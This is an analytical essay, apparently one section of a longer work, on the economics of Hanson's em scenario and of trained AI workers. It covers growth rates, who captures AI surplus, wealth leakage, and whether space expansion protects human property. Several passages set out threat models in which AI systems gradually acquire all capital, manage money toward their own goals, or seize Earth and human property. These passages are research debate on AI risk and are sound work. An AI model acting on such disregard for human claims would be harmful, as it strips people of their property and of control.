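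Hanson calls it only "a reasonable hope" that humans will keep this wealth and become the retirees of the new world. Workers today do not kill pensioners and divide up their savings, partly because doing so would endanger the legal and financial system everybody relies on, and partly because they know and like many pensioners. Ems might hold back for the same reasons, but only if they rely on the same legal, financial and political systems as humans, or closely connected ones, and keep many direct social ties to humans. In 1994 he therefore advised letting ems live, work, borrow and trade among ordinary people, and warned against banishing them to space or treating them as property.

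Working people today also respect pensions because they expect to draw one. No em expects to become human, but Hanson points out that retired ems would be vulnerable in much the same way as humans. They too would be slow, unproductive and dependent on their savings, so a precedent for robbing the slow would threaten every em's retirement. This is probably the best part of the argument, because it gives ems a selfish reason to protect humans.

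The condition about social ties is harder to meet. For an em at the typical speed, a ten-minute phone call with a human takes about a week of subjective time. The em could slow down for the call, but its colleagues would be a week ahead when it came back. Early ems would have human spouses, parents and friends, and some would surely try to keep in touch. But after a calendar year, a typical em would have lived through a thousand subjective years with other ems, and most working ems would be copies made long after those friendships had lapsed. The speed that makes the economy so productive would therefore weaken one of the two protections that Hanson offers for human property.

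### Could an economy double every month?

In the book, Hanson settles on a doubling time of one month for the em economy, compared with 18 months in the 2001 model. It grows faster than today's economy mainly because factories can produce workers as quickly as they produce anything else. He first estimates the doubling time from how long a factory would need to copy itself. Existing 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could reproduce itself in a week, and if the other half took ten times as long, in five weeks. He gets a similar answer from history. Farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. Another jump of the same size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month. If each era also contains roughly as much human experience as the last,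 as Hanson's reading of the past suggests, the age of em would be over in a year or two.

Caplan called this the book's "single craziest claim". He listed several obstacles to growth: zoning, regulation, scarce natural resources, scarce good locations, and any essential task that ems turn out to do badly. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry. He argued that obstacles delayed both but people eventually overcame them, and that the first city or nation to remove the obstacles to an em economy might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered that monthly doubling requires overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, not just a few. He put the chance that ems would achieve this at one in a million at best, and predicted that at least 95 percent of empirical growth economists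 would agree with him.

Economists have since made the bottleneck objection more precise. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese version of an article on AI and the economic future, compares production to a chain only as strong as its weakest link. Tasks depend on one another, so the slow tasks people still do hold back the fast ones machines have taken over. Jones, a Stanford economist on leave to work at Anthropic, thinks that American growth per person, steady at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, might exceed 5 percent if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links. Even the boldest official scenarios have far slower growth than Hanson's. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, reports that in the "extreme" scenario from Anthropic's own economists, output in 2030 is 32.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI, a gain that an economy doubling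 every month would make in about 12 days.

None of this quite refutes Hanson, because his claim is about an economy in which ems can do every job and no human link remains. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* similarly complains that the weak-links model Jones built with Christopher Tonetti has basic parts that a growth economist would have recognized ten years earlier, with nothing particularly "AI" about them. The model is therefore unlikely to change the mind of anyone who expects AI to be unlike earlier automation.

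Still, Hanson's positive evidence is thin. A 3D printer cannot print parts such as motors and electronics, and an economy that doubles must also duplicate the mines, power stations and chip factories needed to make them. The slowest of these to duplicate limits how fast the economy can double. The historical pattern consists of two jumps, and *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions how much one can learn about the future by extending such a trend. Known biases, such as underestimating how long a project will take, are a good reason to correct forecasts, but they don't make trends reliable in general. An em economy might well grow several times faster than today's, but monthly doubling is best treated as an illustration.

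Wages would fall either way, since copies of the contract lawyer need only multiply faster than the demand for lawyers grows. How comfortably humans could retire depends more on the growth rate. People who spend a tenth of their wealth each year would hardly notice the spending if the rest doubled every month, but if it grew by 5 percent a year, their wealth would slowly run down.

### The missing humans

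Caplan also complained that the book barely covers biological humans, whom most readers would regard as their descendants. He suggested giving humans half the pages. Hanson answered that "very little happens" to humans during the em era, so equal treatment would have meant a very short book. Caplan found this bizarre, since humans' sudden wealth would itself be a great change. He wanted to know how happy humans would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to status, religion and party politics.

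Hanson has a point about the children, because a year or two is barely long enough to have one. But the omission weakens the forecast about property. The human share of wealth shrinks in the book because humans spend too much and invest badly, and both depend on how people behave when they suddenly become rich. Whether humans without property starve depends on what other humans donate or vote to give them. Hanson notes that taxing retired humans to support other retired humans would do little harm to the economy, since nobody would work less, but he does not say whether retired humans would agree to the tax.

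### How much applies to trained AI

Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. The writer Calum Chace called this dogmatic in a review that Hanson quotes in *Chace on Age of Em*. Hanson replied that thinking one of two events is more likely to come first is no more dogmatic than thinking the other is. The evidence so far supports Chace, since trained AI systems already do a lot of skilled work.

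Hanson has not given up the scenario. When he wrote the book, he put the chance that it would be a useful guide at 5 percent or more, but he later raised it to 80 percent. He argued that ordinary software would take over jobs gradually and that ems, once they were cheap, would win many of those jobs back. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compared ems with large language models and discussed reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. He was still presenting the book in 2026, when he gave a talk for the Foresight Institute in Puerto Rico. The 80 percent estimate now looks far too high, because it assumes that trained AI will leave ems plenty to do.

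In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson lists fast population growth, low wages and high economic growth among the results that do not depend on ems' personalities. A dispute with Caplan gives a rough idea of how much does depend on them. Caplan, who thinks people would copy only the most "robot-like" workers, checked five random pages and judged the book about 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson went through the same pages and counted 19 usable verdicts, 12 of them against him. Six of those 12 came from Caplan's view of em personality. The two opponents did the scoring themselves and covered only five pages, so this is weak evidence that about a third of the details (6 of 19) would be in doubt for AI workers with unfamiliar personalities.

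The contract-lawyer argument is simpler for trained AI. No original has to decide whether a copy's life would be worth living, so if the developer alone decides, copying can continue until the wage falls to the cost of running a copy. Companies already use models much like spurs, routinely starting a copy for one task and shutting it down afterwards. The case for safe retirement applies less well to trained AI. A trained AI worker has no human relatives and, unless someone arranges it, no savings or old age to worry about. It would share a legal system with humans only if people designed things that way. In footnotes written in 1994, Hanson applied his advice about integration to any AI capable of wanting to revolt, and recommended the same mix of assets to people who expect AI to arrive before ems.

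### Reading a scenario as evidence

A scenario as detailed as Hanson's is useful for finding consequences that are left out of short equations. The growth models don't include phone calls between fast and slow minds, or lenders refusing credit to a defaulter's copies, yet both matter to whether humans get paid. But detail does not make a forecast more likely. If twenty independent steps each have a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 12 percent. Hanson was modest about this, expecting the book to be informative about at least 30 percent of future situations even if its main assumptions held.

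Hanson's method is least informative about human property. He assumes working markets and contracts and asks how ems would behave within them, so his results are not evidence that ems would keep those institutions. He acknowledges that outcomes for humans are harder to predict because humans are marginal to the em world, and he told Caplan that he could say little about what happens to them after the first year or two. Someone who retired at 40 when the ems arrived would be 42 at the end of that forecast and would still have decades of living expenses to cover.

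## Who receives the surplus: owned and self-owning AI workers

Whether humans can live off the AI economy for decades depends on who collects what AI workers earn. A worker's surplus is what it earns beyond its running cost. An owned AI worker's surplus goes to its owner, presumably a person or a company. A self-owning AI worker keeps its earnings and can hold property and owe debts, so its surplus may go first to its lenders and later to itself.

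### Three arrangements

Suppose an AI worker costs $20,000 a year to run, half for hardware and half for energy, cooling and space. In the early years it earns $30,000 a year, which leaves a surplus of $10,000. Later, copying pushes its wage down to $20,000 and the surplus disappears. The table shows what human owners and lenders would receive from this worker each year. It leaves out the money for energy, cooling and space, which goes to the owners of the power stations and the land.

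| Arrangement | Worker earns $30,000 | Worker earns $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A human owns the worker and its hardware | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| The worker owns itself and is repaying a human lender for its hardware | $10,000 to $20,000 | $10,000 |
| The worker owns itself, has no debts and rents its hardware from a human | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The worker owns itself, has no debts and has paid off its hardware | nothing | nothing |

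While wages are high, the amount an indebted worker pays its lenders depends on bargaining. If plenty of people want to finance copies of a good worker, they can charge little more than the cost of the hardware, and the worker keeps most of its surplus. If loans are scarce, lenders can demand nearly all of it. At the lower wage there is no surplus to bargain over, so a human gets the same $10,000 from owning the worker, lending to it or renting hardware to it.

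Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, has a general version of this result. In Korinek's simplest case output is

Y = T^α·(A_h·L_h + A_m·L_m)^(1−α)

where T is a fixed factor such as land, L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m measure how productive each kind is. Rent on the fixed factor takes the share α of output. In the long-run state that supports the most humans, each machine receives exactly its upkeep, while humans receive their own wages and all the rent. Korinek gives two readings of this state. Either humans own everything, including the machines, or the machines are "emancipated but broke".

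Once wages have fallen to running cost, humans lose income when AI workers acquire hardware or land, not when the workers become legally free. A worker that has paid off its hardware collects the return that used to go to a human. After setting aside enough to replace worn-out machines, it can buy more hardware, company shares or land. Leakage is the part of newly created wealth that goes to AI workers instead of existing human owners.

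### Would ems be slaves?

Today's AI systems belong to companies, and nobody pays them. Hanson's ems mostly borrow, work and repay as free people do. In 2016 he and Caplan argued over whether this was realistic. Caplan expects the large majority of ems to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argues that most people would not regard ems as human, so the law would not protect them, and that humans would choose which brains to copy and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. Apart from morals and law, he thinks the only thing that stops employers from treating workers as slaves is not knowing what each worker can do. An employer could find out what an em can do by making a few dozen copies of it and giving them life-or-death incentives to excel, and could then threaten all later copies with horrible pain if they did worse.

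In a reply that Econlib (2016) published, Hanson pointed out that he had never claimed ems would not be slaves, only that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be. He then read up on the economics of slavery. In the resulting review, *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate rights that an owner can combine in different ways:

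- Under full control, the owner uses the threat of pain to force specific actions, as in galleys, mines and cotton fields.
- Under mixed control, the worker has some discretion and keeps some income. This was more common for domestic slaves and in complex jobs, and some of these slaves eventually bought their freedom.
- Under debt, the worker owes a fixed payment or a percentage of income but chooses the job and the home.
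- Under ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the worker or the worker's associates.

Hanson concludes that full control suits simple work that an overseer can easily watch. Most em jobs would be complex, and a resentful worker in a complex job can do a lot of damage. Lenders could collect most of the money without ruining the worker's motivation, so "debt should be good enough". He concedes that ems would be easier to monitor and less able to escape, and that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive enslaved em could fill a whole slave sector.

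Some of the history in the review is wrong. Hanson put slaves at about 10 percent of the population of the American South, but *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Bradley Hansen, 2016) gives figures from at least 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina. Hanson also suggested that credit market failure might explain why planters did not turn their slaves into debtors, though he thought another explanation more likely. Hansen replied that historians have found well-developed credit markets in the South that financed the purchase of slaves. Those markets did not lend to slaves who wanted to buy themselves, but they show that sophisticated finance can support slavery as well as replace it. Hanson also says that most slave populations dwindled because interest rates were too high for owners to wait for a child to grow up. That explanation does not carry over to ems, because a copied em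 can start work at once.

They also disagreed about whether employers would copy only docile people. In a later round, which Hanson reports in *My Caplan Turing Test*, Caplan argued that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners save the expense of torturing and scaring them, and that this was why American owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers". Hanson answered that docility could matter that much only if rebellions were frequent and costly, which would be a reason to hire free workers instead. He also doubted that docile people are good at work that requires creativity, initiative or persuading others. Caplan offered the Soviet Union's nuclear scientists as a counterexample. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson notes that Caplan called this example "powerful" while accepting that Soviet and Nazi slaves were normally unproductive. Hanson also repeats there that the first brain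 scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment for their ems or die against their will.

The size of the surplus probably matters more than any of this. A commenter on Hanson's review pointed out that if ems earned only 0.1 percent above subsistence, a monitoring system that cost 0.1 percent of an em's upkeep would use up the owner's entire gain. Slavery is therefore most tempting in the early years, while wages are still high and the law is unsettled, and Hanson's case gets stronger as wages fall.

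Caplan's outcome is better for human wealth, since humans would be "fabulously rich and safe". Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, but if they were, this wealth would depend on cruelty on an enormous scale. Developers of trained AI have no volunteers to persuade and own the system from the start, so outright ownership is the default.

### If AI workers cannot save

Humans might receive nearly all the surplus even if AI workers own themselves. Tom Davidson argues this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a response to a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. That paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, holds that humans could lose their influence step by step without any AI seizing power. Davidson argues that if AI workers earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to the humans who own the capital. If they earn subsistence wages, they spend everything on the computing power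 they run on and save nothing. If they earn more than that, governments can tax their income at over 50 percent and give the money to humans. Davidson expects wealth to become very concentrated, because only a small fraction of humans own much capital, so he argues only that some humans would stay rich and powerful.

A commenter objected that the same reasoning about subsistence would imply that monkeys had nothing to fear from humans, because humans would reproduce until they lived at subsistence level. Someone defending Davidson's argument replied that no part of the human economy is set up to give monkeys what they want, whereas an AI economy would serve whoever had money to spend, and that would be humans.

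This reply works only while the AI workers honour human claims. In the example based on Barnett's equation, AI workers at subsistence receive labour's 60 percent share of output and spend all of it on chips, electricity and space. They have no savings, but together they run the power stations, the banks and probably the police. Most farming populations in history also lived near subsistence, and they displaced foragers across most of the world.

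The commenter also compared AI workers to companies. Competition pushes a company's costs up towards its revenue, so in theory no company should accumulate anything. In practice, some earn more than they spend for a while, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage from their size or their network of customers. A few AI workers could do the same while the average one stayed poor. The defender accepted that wages would probably not be exactly at the limit but thought they might be pretty close.

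Taxing the exceptions could be difficult. An AI worker that buys a faster processor is consuming and investing at once, whereas a human who buys dinner is clearly consuming. The commenter expected AI workers to form legal organizations that blurred the distinction between the two further, making the workers about as hard to tax as corporations are now.

Davidson also makes an argument that doesn't depend on wages, which is that competition gives humans no reason to let AI workers own anything. A person can let an AI system run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. AI systems would then own property only for some other reason, such as people sympathizing with them, or AI systems pursuing their own goals with money they manage for someone else.

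### How fast ownership could leak away

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge expects humans' share to shrink towards zero even if peace and the rule of law hold and humans start out owning everything. Millidge compares humans to the landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance as countries industrialized.

The most valuable assets in an AI economy may be of kinds that hardly exist yet, so owning most of today's assets does not guarantee owning those. Index funds only partly solve this problem because they mostly hold established companies, and much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones. A fast-growing new company may also need so little outside money that its founders keep most of it. If those founders are self-owning AI workers, human investors would have little chance to buy in.

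Lenders would miss some of the surplus even on the deals they made. Suppose one AI worker could earn $100,000 a year with a certain machine and another could earn $60,000. The lender cannot tell them apart and wants to do business with both, so it charges each $60,000, and the more productive one keeps $40,000. To capture the whole surplus, humans would need to have a monopoly on capital and know exactly how much each borrower could pay. In a fast-changing economy, borrowers would usually know more about that than lenders.

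Even a small leak adds up, because the wealth that has escaped also grows. If the human share falls by a fraction x each time total wealth doubles, then after n doublings humans own

share = (1 − x)^n

If the whole human share shrinks by x per doubling, it halves after about 69 doublings when x is 1 percent and about 7 when x is 10 percent. If AI workers instead take only that percentage of the new gains on human wealth, the share halves after about 138 and 14 doublings, respectively.

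Human wealth still grows in all of these cases. If humans lose 10 percent of their share each time total wealth doubles, their wealth grows by 80 percent per doubling. After seven doublings, the world is 128 times as rich as it was and humans are 61 times as rich. Their wealth would stop growing only if they lost half their share at every doubling.

If wealth doubles every 18 months, the rate in Hanson's 2001 model, 69 doublings take about a century and 7 take about ten years. But 69 doublings would make the world nearly 600 billion billion times as rich, and an economy confined to Earth would almost certainly run out of land and energy long before that. Even a millionfold increase, which takes 20 doublings, would be a lot to expect. After 20 doublings, humans would still own 82 percent of all wealth if they lost 1 percent of their share per doubling, and 12 percent if they lost 10 percent.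 A 1 percent loss per doubling is therefore close to harmless, and the argument depends on whether the true rate is much higher.

Millidge guesses that established owners get less than half of the new value in today's economy. If humans lost half the gains on their wealth, the human share would halve in about two and a half doublings. Today, however, the value that established owners don't get goes to other humans, mostly founders and early employees. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect this turnover to disappear once "the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". An owned AI worker that founds a successful company enriches its owner. Millidge's estimate therefore applies to self-owning AI workers, and Millidge agrees that there is little direct economic incentive to create them. Millidge expects them to come from mistakes, from hostile humans,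 or from companies gradually giving their systems more autonomy.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach Millidge's conclusion by a different route. In one of their scenarios, AI systems control the income from their own services and use it to build up physical capital, while respecting what humans own. The three economists expect the AI-owned share of all capital to approach 100 percent, which they say is no different, for a country's residents, from foreigners owning the capital. They do not derive this expectation, because their framework leaves out saving behaviour. In their long-run equations, nearly all income goes to physical capital and almost none to AI software. Humans could then keep a stable share of capital if they earned the same return as the AI systems and reinvested the same fraction of it. For the human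 share to vanish, the AI systems would have to save more or invest better than humans.

### Which humans own the capital

Trammell and Patel ask who among humans would get the money if humans kept all the capital. Today, inequality in capital ownership partly corrects itself. When the rich invest more, there are more machines per worker, so each machine becomes a little less useful and wages rise. Robots that need no workers stay useful however many there are, so this correction stops.

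Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel put it well above 0.9 for company shares. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the poorer half own 1 percent. About 42 percent of Americans own no shares, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own, so growth in the value of existing holdings does nothing for them.

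People in the poorer half who have any wealth hold about half of it in housing, and Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is close to the worst asset to own in an automated economy. It contributes nothing to making computers, robots or energy. Little of its value comes from the land, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Start-ups are the assets likely to grow fastest, but ordinary savers mostly cannot buy them. Privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

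Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 if everyone saved and invested alike after full automation. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In practice some people save more than others, and their share of wealth grows over time. They expect nearly all wealth to end up with people who start rich, save almost all they earn, commit their heirs to doing the same, and take roughly the amount of risk that maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth (the Kelly rule). Anyone who spent the family fortune could never earn it back by working. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep tax on capital, coordinated between countries, could prevent this concentration of wealth.

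A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in a comment under the essay that AI systems will probably end up owning the capital, and referred readers to Millidge. Trammell and Patel's reasoning supports the objection. Apart from starting rich, the qualities they list would suit an AI owner better than a human one, and they mention that AI systems may find it much easier to commit to a policy. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) had named greater patience and higher productivity as ways for AI systems to gain resources legally.

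Human owners' head start in wealth delays this but does not prevent it. Suppose self-owning AI workers begin with a thousandth of all wealth and reinvest everything at 10 percent a year, while human owners spend enough that their wealth grows at 7 percent. The AI workers would own half of all wealth after about 250 years. Even a few atypical AI workers that earn more than their upkeep and save all of the difference could gradually buy out the human owners, just as a few workers willing to copy themselves can drive down the wage in a whole trade.

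The legal owner may also matter less than who makes the decisions. Trammell and Patel expect slow-spending trusts and charitable foundations to hold a growing share of wealth, with AI systems choosing the investments. A family trust would legally remain human property even if an AI system managed it for centuries.

### When a smaller share buys less land

People whose income grows 61-fold while total income grows 128-fold are much better off as long as factories can make whatever they want to buy. But if land keeps a constant share of income, rents rise 128-fold, and humans who could once have rented all the land can now afford less than half of it. The amount people can buy of anything in fixed supply depends on their share of total income, however large that income is.

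Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, think humans would notice this late. At first AI systems would mostly compete for things that people don't consume, such as silicon, and humans would enjoy cheap goods. Later they would bid up the price of land and energy. The human population could decline without anyone starving, if more and more couples decided that they could not afford to give children the space and prospects they wanted. Korinek proves in the earlier model that, if machines keep getting more productive, human wages and the human population both shrink towards zero unless humans keep all the rent from fixed factors, AI systems have no use for the particular factors that humans need, or AI systems depend on something that only human labour can produce.

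People who own the land they live from are safe from rising rents until they sell it. Korinek and Stiglitz expect many to be tempted to sell, because humans may be less patient than AI systems and an AI buyer could earn more from the land and so offer a higher price. They suggest forbidding humans to sell such land to AI systems, which would create a kind of human "reservation". For energy, which people use up, they suggest giving people permanent rights to a certain amount per year, or an income that rises with its price. All of this assumes that the AI systems respect the reservation.

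Bostrom's very poor rentiers would live in a world where these protections failed or never existed. *Superintelligence 18* quotes a passage in which they might be unable to afford the anti-ageing medicine, virtual reality and enhancements around them. But Bostrom expects human owners of capital to become very rich at first, according to *Superintelligence 17*, another instalment of the same online reading guide. Poverty would come later if every new human, em or other AI received a share of a common pool, as under an equal basic income. It would not come if parents had to provide for their children and copies out of their own wealth.

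*Superintelligence 18* doubts that most humans would end up so poor. Humans with investments should do well unless someone seizes much of their property or tricks them out of it, or their own numbers grow enormously. Population growth would erode their wealth slowly. If human wealth stopped growing while the population grew by 1 percent a year, wealth per person would halve every 70 years, and birth rates are currently falling. People with few assets, or with assets that the AI economy does not need, could become poor rentiers much sooner, once land and energy prices rose faster than their incomes. Natural resources earn about 5 percent of the world's income today. Trammell and Patel think that share could stay low for a long time, but they presume it will rise to 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

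## Physical limits: whether expansion into space relieves the pressure

If land and energy end up earning nearly all income, humans will have to own land and energy to keep up. Optimists reply that AI workers could expand into space and leave Earth to the people who already own it. They note that the Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, that many materials scarce here are plentiful in asteroids, and that computers need neither air nor soil. The quantities are right, but the argument does not cover when those resources would become available or who would own them.

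### Counting the doublings

People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. Sunlight strikes Earth at about 174,000 terawatts, so energy use could double about 13 times before it matched that rate. Matching the Sun's entire output would take about 44 doublings from today's level.

| Growth of energy use | Time to match the sunlight striking Earth | Time to match the Sun's whole output |
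|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | about 300 years | about 1,000 years |
| Doubling every year | 13 years | 44 years |
| Doubling every month | 13 months | 3 years 8 months |

The monthly rate is Hanson's figure for the em economy. The yearly rate comes from a physicist interviewed on Forethought's podcast, who estimated how fast a self-copying economy could grow if labour were free. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and got roughly one doubling a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Earth has room for 13 doublings, and space adds 31 more. Those extra doublings would take more than 700 years at 3 percent growth, but only 31 months at Hanson's rate.

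Earth still has plenty of unused energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate that people could use 100 times as much energy as they do now by capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts. Ordinary solar panels convert only about a fifth of that light, so they would need to cover closer to 10 percent, which would still leave farmland untouched.

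Heat may become a problem before all the available sunlight is in use. Solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that would have warmed the planet anyway, but fusion plants and power beamed from space add heat. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that fusion plants producing half as much power as Earth receives from the Sun would warm it by tens of degrees. Energy use would reach that level after 12 doublings. By a rough calculation, six or seven doublings would warm the planet by one degree. Hanson's em cities could tolerate far more warming than people and crops could. Human landowners could lose their harvests to the heat even if they kept title to all their land.

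Better computers could get more work out of each watt. *The future of growth* quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that if computing power kept doubling every two years, which he thought highly unlikely, it would reach the physical maximum for a one-kilogram computer in about 250 years. Computers can therefore still improve a great deal, but this doesn't relieve Malthusian pressure for long, because lower running costs make more copies profitable.

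Human ownership can also shrink further as the number of doublings grows. If humans lose 1 percent of their share each time total wealth doubles, they own 64 percent of all wealth after 44 doublings. If they lose 10 percent each time, they own only 1 percent. But 1 percent of the Sun's output is about 20 million times the sunlight that strikes Earth, so humans who kept even a small stake in space industry would be extremely rich. If they owned only Earth, they would receive one part in two billion of the Sun's energy.

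### Light speed and the cube of time

Beyond the Sun, the next large source of energy is a long way off. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that the nearest other star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light years away. Suppose AI workers nevertheless spread out in every direction at the speed of light, c, which nothing can exceed. After t years they have reached a sphere of volume

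V = (4/3)·π·(c·t)³

and that volume is growing at a yearly rate of

(dV/dt)/V = 3/t

After 100 years the rate is 3 percent, and after 1,000 years it is 0.3 percent. In practice it would be lower still, because the disc of our galaxy is only about 1,000 light years thick, and once the sphere is wider than that, much of the new volume is nearly empty.

If settlers spread outward at a constant speed, the volume they can reach grows with the cube of time, so its growth rate after t years is 3/t. A population that grows by a steady percentage becomes more crowded every year once 3/t falls below that percentage. This happens after a century with 3 percent annual growth, after 4.3 years with yearly doubling (about when the first travellers reach Proxima Centauri), and after four months with monthly doubling. Cubic growth is faster than the linear growth Malthus forecast for harvests, but exponential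 growth still overtakes it. Expansion into space can therefore only delay the point at which either growth slows or someone restricts copying.

### Distance at a thousand times human speed

In 1994 Hanson wrote that communication delays would make Earth feel bigger to fast ems, and that colonizing space would seem "a slower and more forbidding prospect". The table shows how long a signal takes to arrive and how long that delay feels to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, the typical speed in Hanson's book.

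| Destination | One-way delay | Subjective delay |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite 500 km up | 0.002 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Opposite side of Earth | 0.07 seconds | about a minute |
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | about 20 minutes |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 2 to 15 days |
| Proxima Centauri | 4.25 years | 4,250 years |

An em would therefore wait between four days and a month of subjective time for an answer to a question sent to Mars. It could get there without a rocket by being transmitted as data to hardware at the other end, but it would then be out of touch with everyone it had worked with. Hanson added that interest rates would seem lower to fast minds, since they would wait much longer, subjectively, for the same return. That makes slow projects, including most space projects, less attractive to them.

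Cheap energy near Mars would therefore do little to lower rents close to the main cities, just as cheap pasture in Montana does little to lower rents in Manhattan. The AI economy would start on Earth, so those cities would be on or near the planet where humans live. Some work could still move away. An AI worker running a long simulation might not need to consult anyone for a subjective month, and a retired em running slowly would hardly notice the communication delay.

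Low orbit has almost none of these drawbacks, and companies are already looking at it. Avi Parrack, who led a Forethought report on data centres in orbit, explained the case for them on Forethought's podcast. Sunlight there is stronger and nearly constant, so energy would be cheaper, and Parrack thinks cooling may not be a major obstacle. The plan depends on SpaceX's Starship rocket bringing launch costs down towards $100 per kilogram. Lauren Tokos, writing for Brookings in June 2026, saw a "feasibility gap". If the satellites weigh 10 kilograms for every kilowatt they produce, launching enough of them to match all present human energy use would cost about $20 trillion at $100 per kilogram. That is roughly a sixth of annual world output, excluding the cost of the satellites themselves. It is expensive, but a fast-growing economy could afford it.

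### One part in two billion

If AI systems surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, they could leave a gap for Earth and lose only a tiny fraction of the sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that this is no reason to expect them to do it. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it. By the same reasoning, a gap would give the AI systems slightly less energy, so they would leave one only if they cared about Earth or something on it.

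Humans could pay for the sunlight that reaches Earth only if they used it to make something worth more to the AI systems than what those systems could make with it themselves, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. Comparative advantage doesn't solve this, because the usual calculation assumes that both trading partners go on existing. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was not always worth the cost of their hay. Yudkowsky is also not much reassured that some AI systems might be content with a few gigawatts, because companies would then build more ambitious ones.

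Many of the LessWrong readers who commented on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* disliked its Arnault example. One estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. That share of his fortune is more than a million times larger than the share of the Sun's output that Earth needs. Defenders of the essay answered that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, and that humans have no special reason to expect a superintelligence to choose them. Another reader replied that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift.

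One commenter wanted Yudkowsky to answer the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who has argued that superintelligences might care about humans a little. Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, broadly agrees. If they are right, one part in two billion seems small enough to spare. The best reply in the discussion is that caring a little may not be enough. An AI system that valued each human life at one dollar would pay about $8 billion to save everyone, but the planet might be worth far more than that as raw material.

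An AI system could also keep people alive while giving up fewer resources than it would by leaving Earth alone. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would be enough for everybody. That is about five millionths of the sunlight Earth receives. A system that cared only about human survival could house people somewhere compact and use the rest of the planet, so they would live but lose everything they owned. Respecting their property would require more than a little kindness. A commenter asked whether people could respect the property rights of dogs, and how anyone could confirm that a dog had not been cheated in a sale.

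Yudkowsky is writing about superintelligences that have no interest in humans, and the AI workers in a Malthusian economy might be very different. But their poverty would make Earth's sunlight more tempting. If each worker runs on a kilowatt and collectors convert a fifth of the light to electricity, the sunlight striking Earth could power about 35 trillion more workers. That sunlight is only one part in two billion of the Sun's output, which is negligible for the economy as a whole, but it would be worth a great deal to whoever profited from those workers.

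Human property's small share of total wealth does help protect it if seizing it is costly. If a war, or a panic among investors about whose property would be next, cost even slightly more than one two-billionth of total wealth, seizure would not be worthwhile. Fairly weak protections of other kinds might therefore be enough, though abundance in space does not protect human property by itself. This holds only once AI workers have the rest of the Sun's energy, because while they are confined to Earth, human property is nearly all there is to take.

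### Colonists who burn what they find

Humans who stay at home could also profit from expansion if they financed it and the colonists paid them back. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, gives reasons to doubt that the most distant colonists would. In his model, small craft called seeds land at stars or other "oases", build up an economy there and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce title to an empty oasis, least of all against seeds travelling at a large fraction of light speed, so each one belongs to whoever lands first. Where empty oases are still plentiful, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

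G = R/(C·A)

R is the amount of resources a colony has available for seeds when it launches them, C is the amount one seed requires, and A is the number of seeds the colony has to launch for one to survive the journey.

Suppose G is 2 for the colonists furthest out, so their numbers double with each generation. Some of them could launch a little earlier or fly a little further, found only 1.5 new colonies each, and still multiply. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This repeats until G is exactly 1 at the front. A colony there has put the wealth of its oasis into speed. It may launch a trillion seeds, but on average only one founds another colony.

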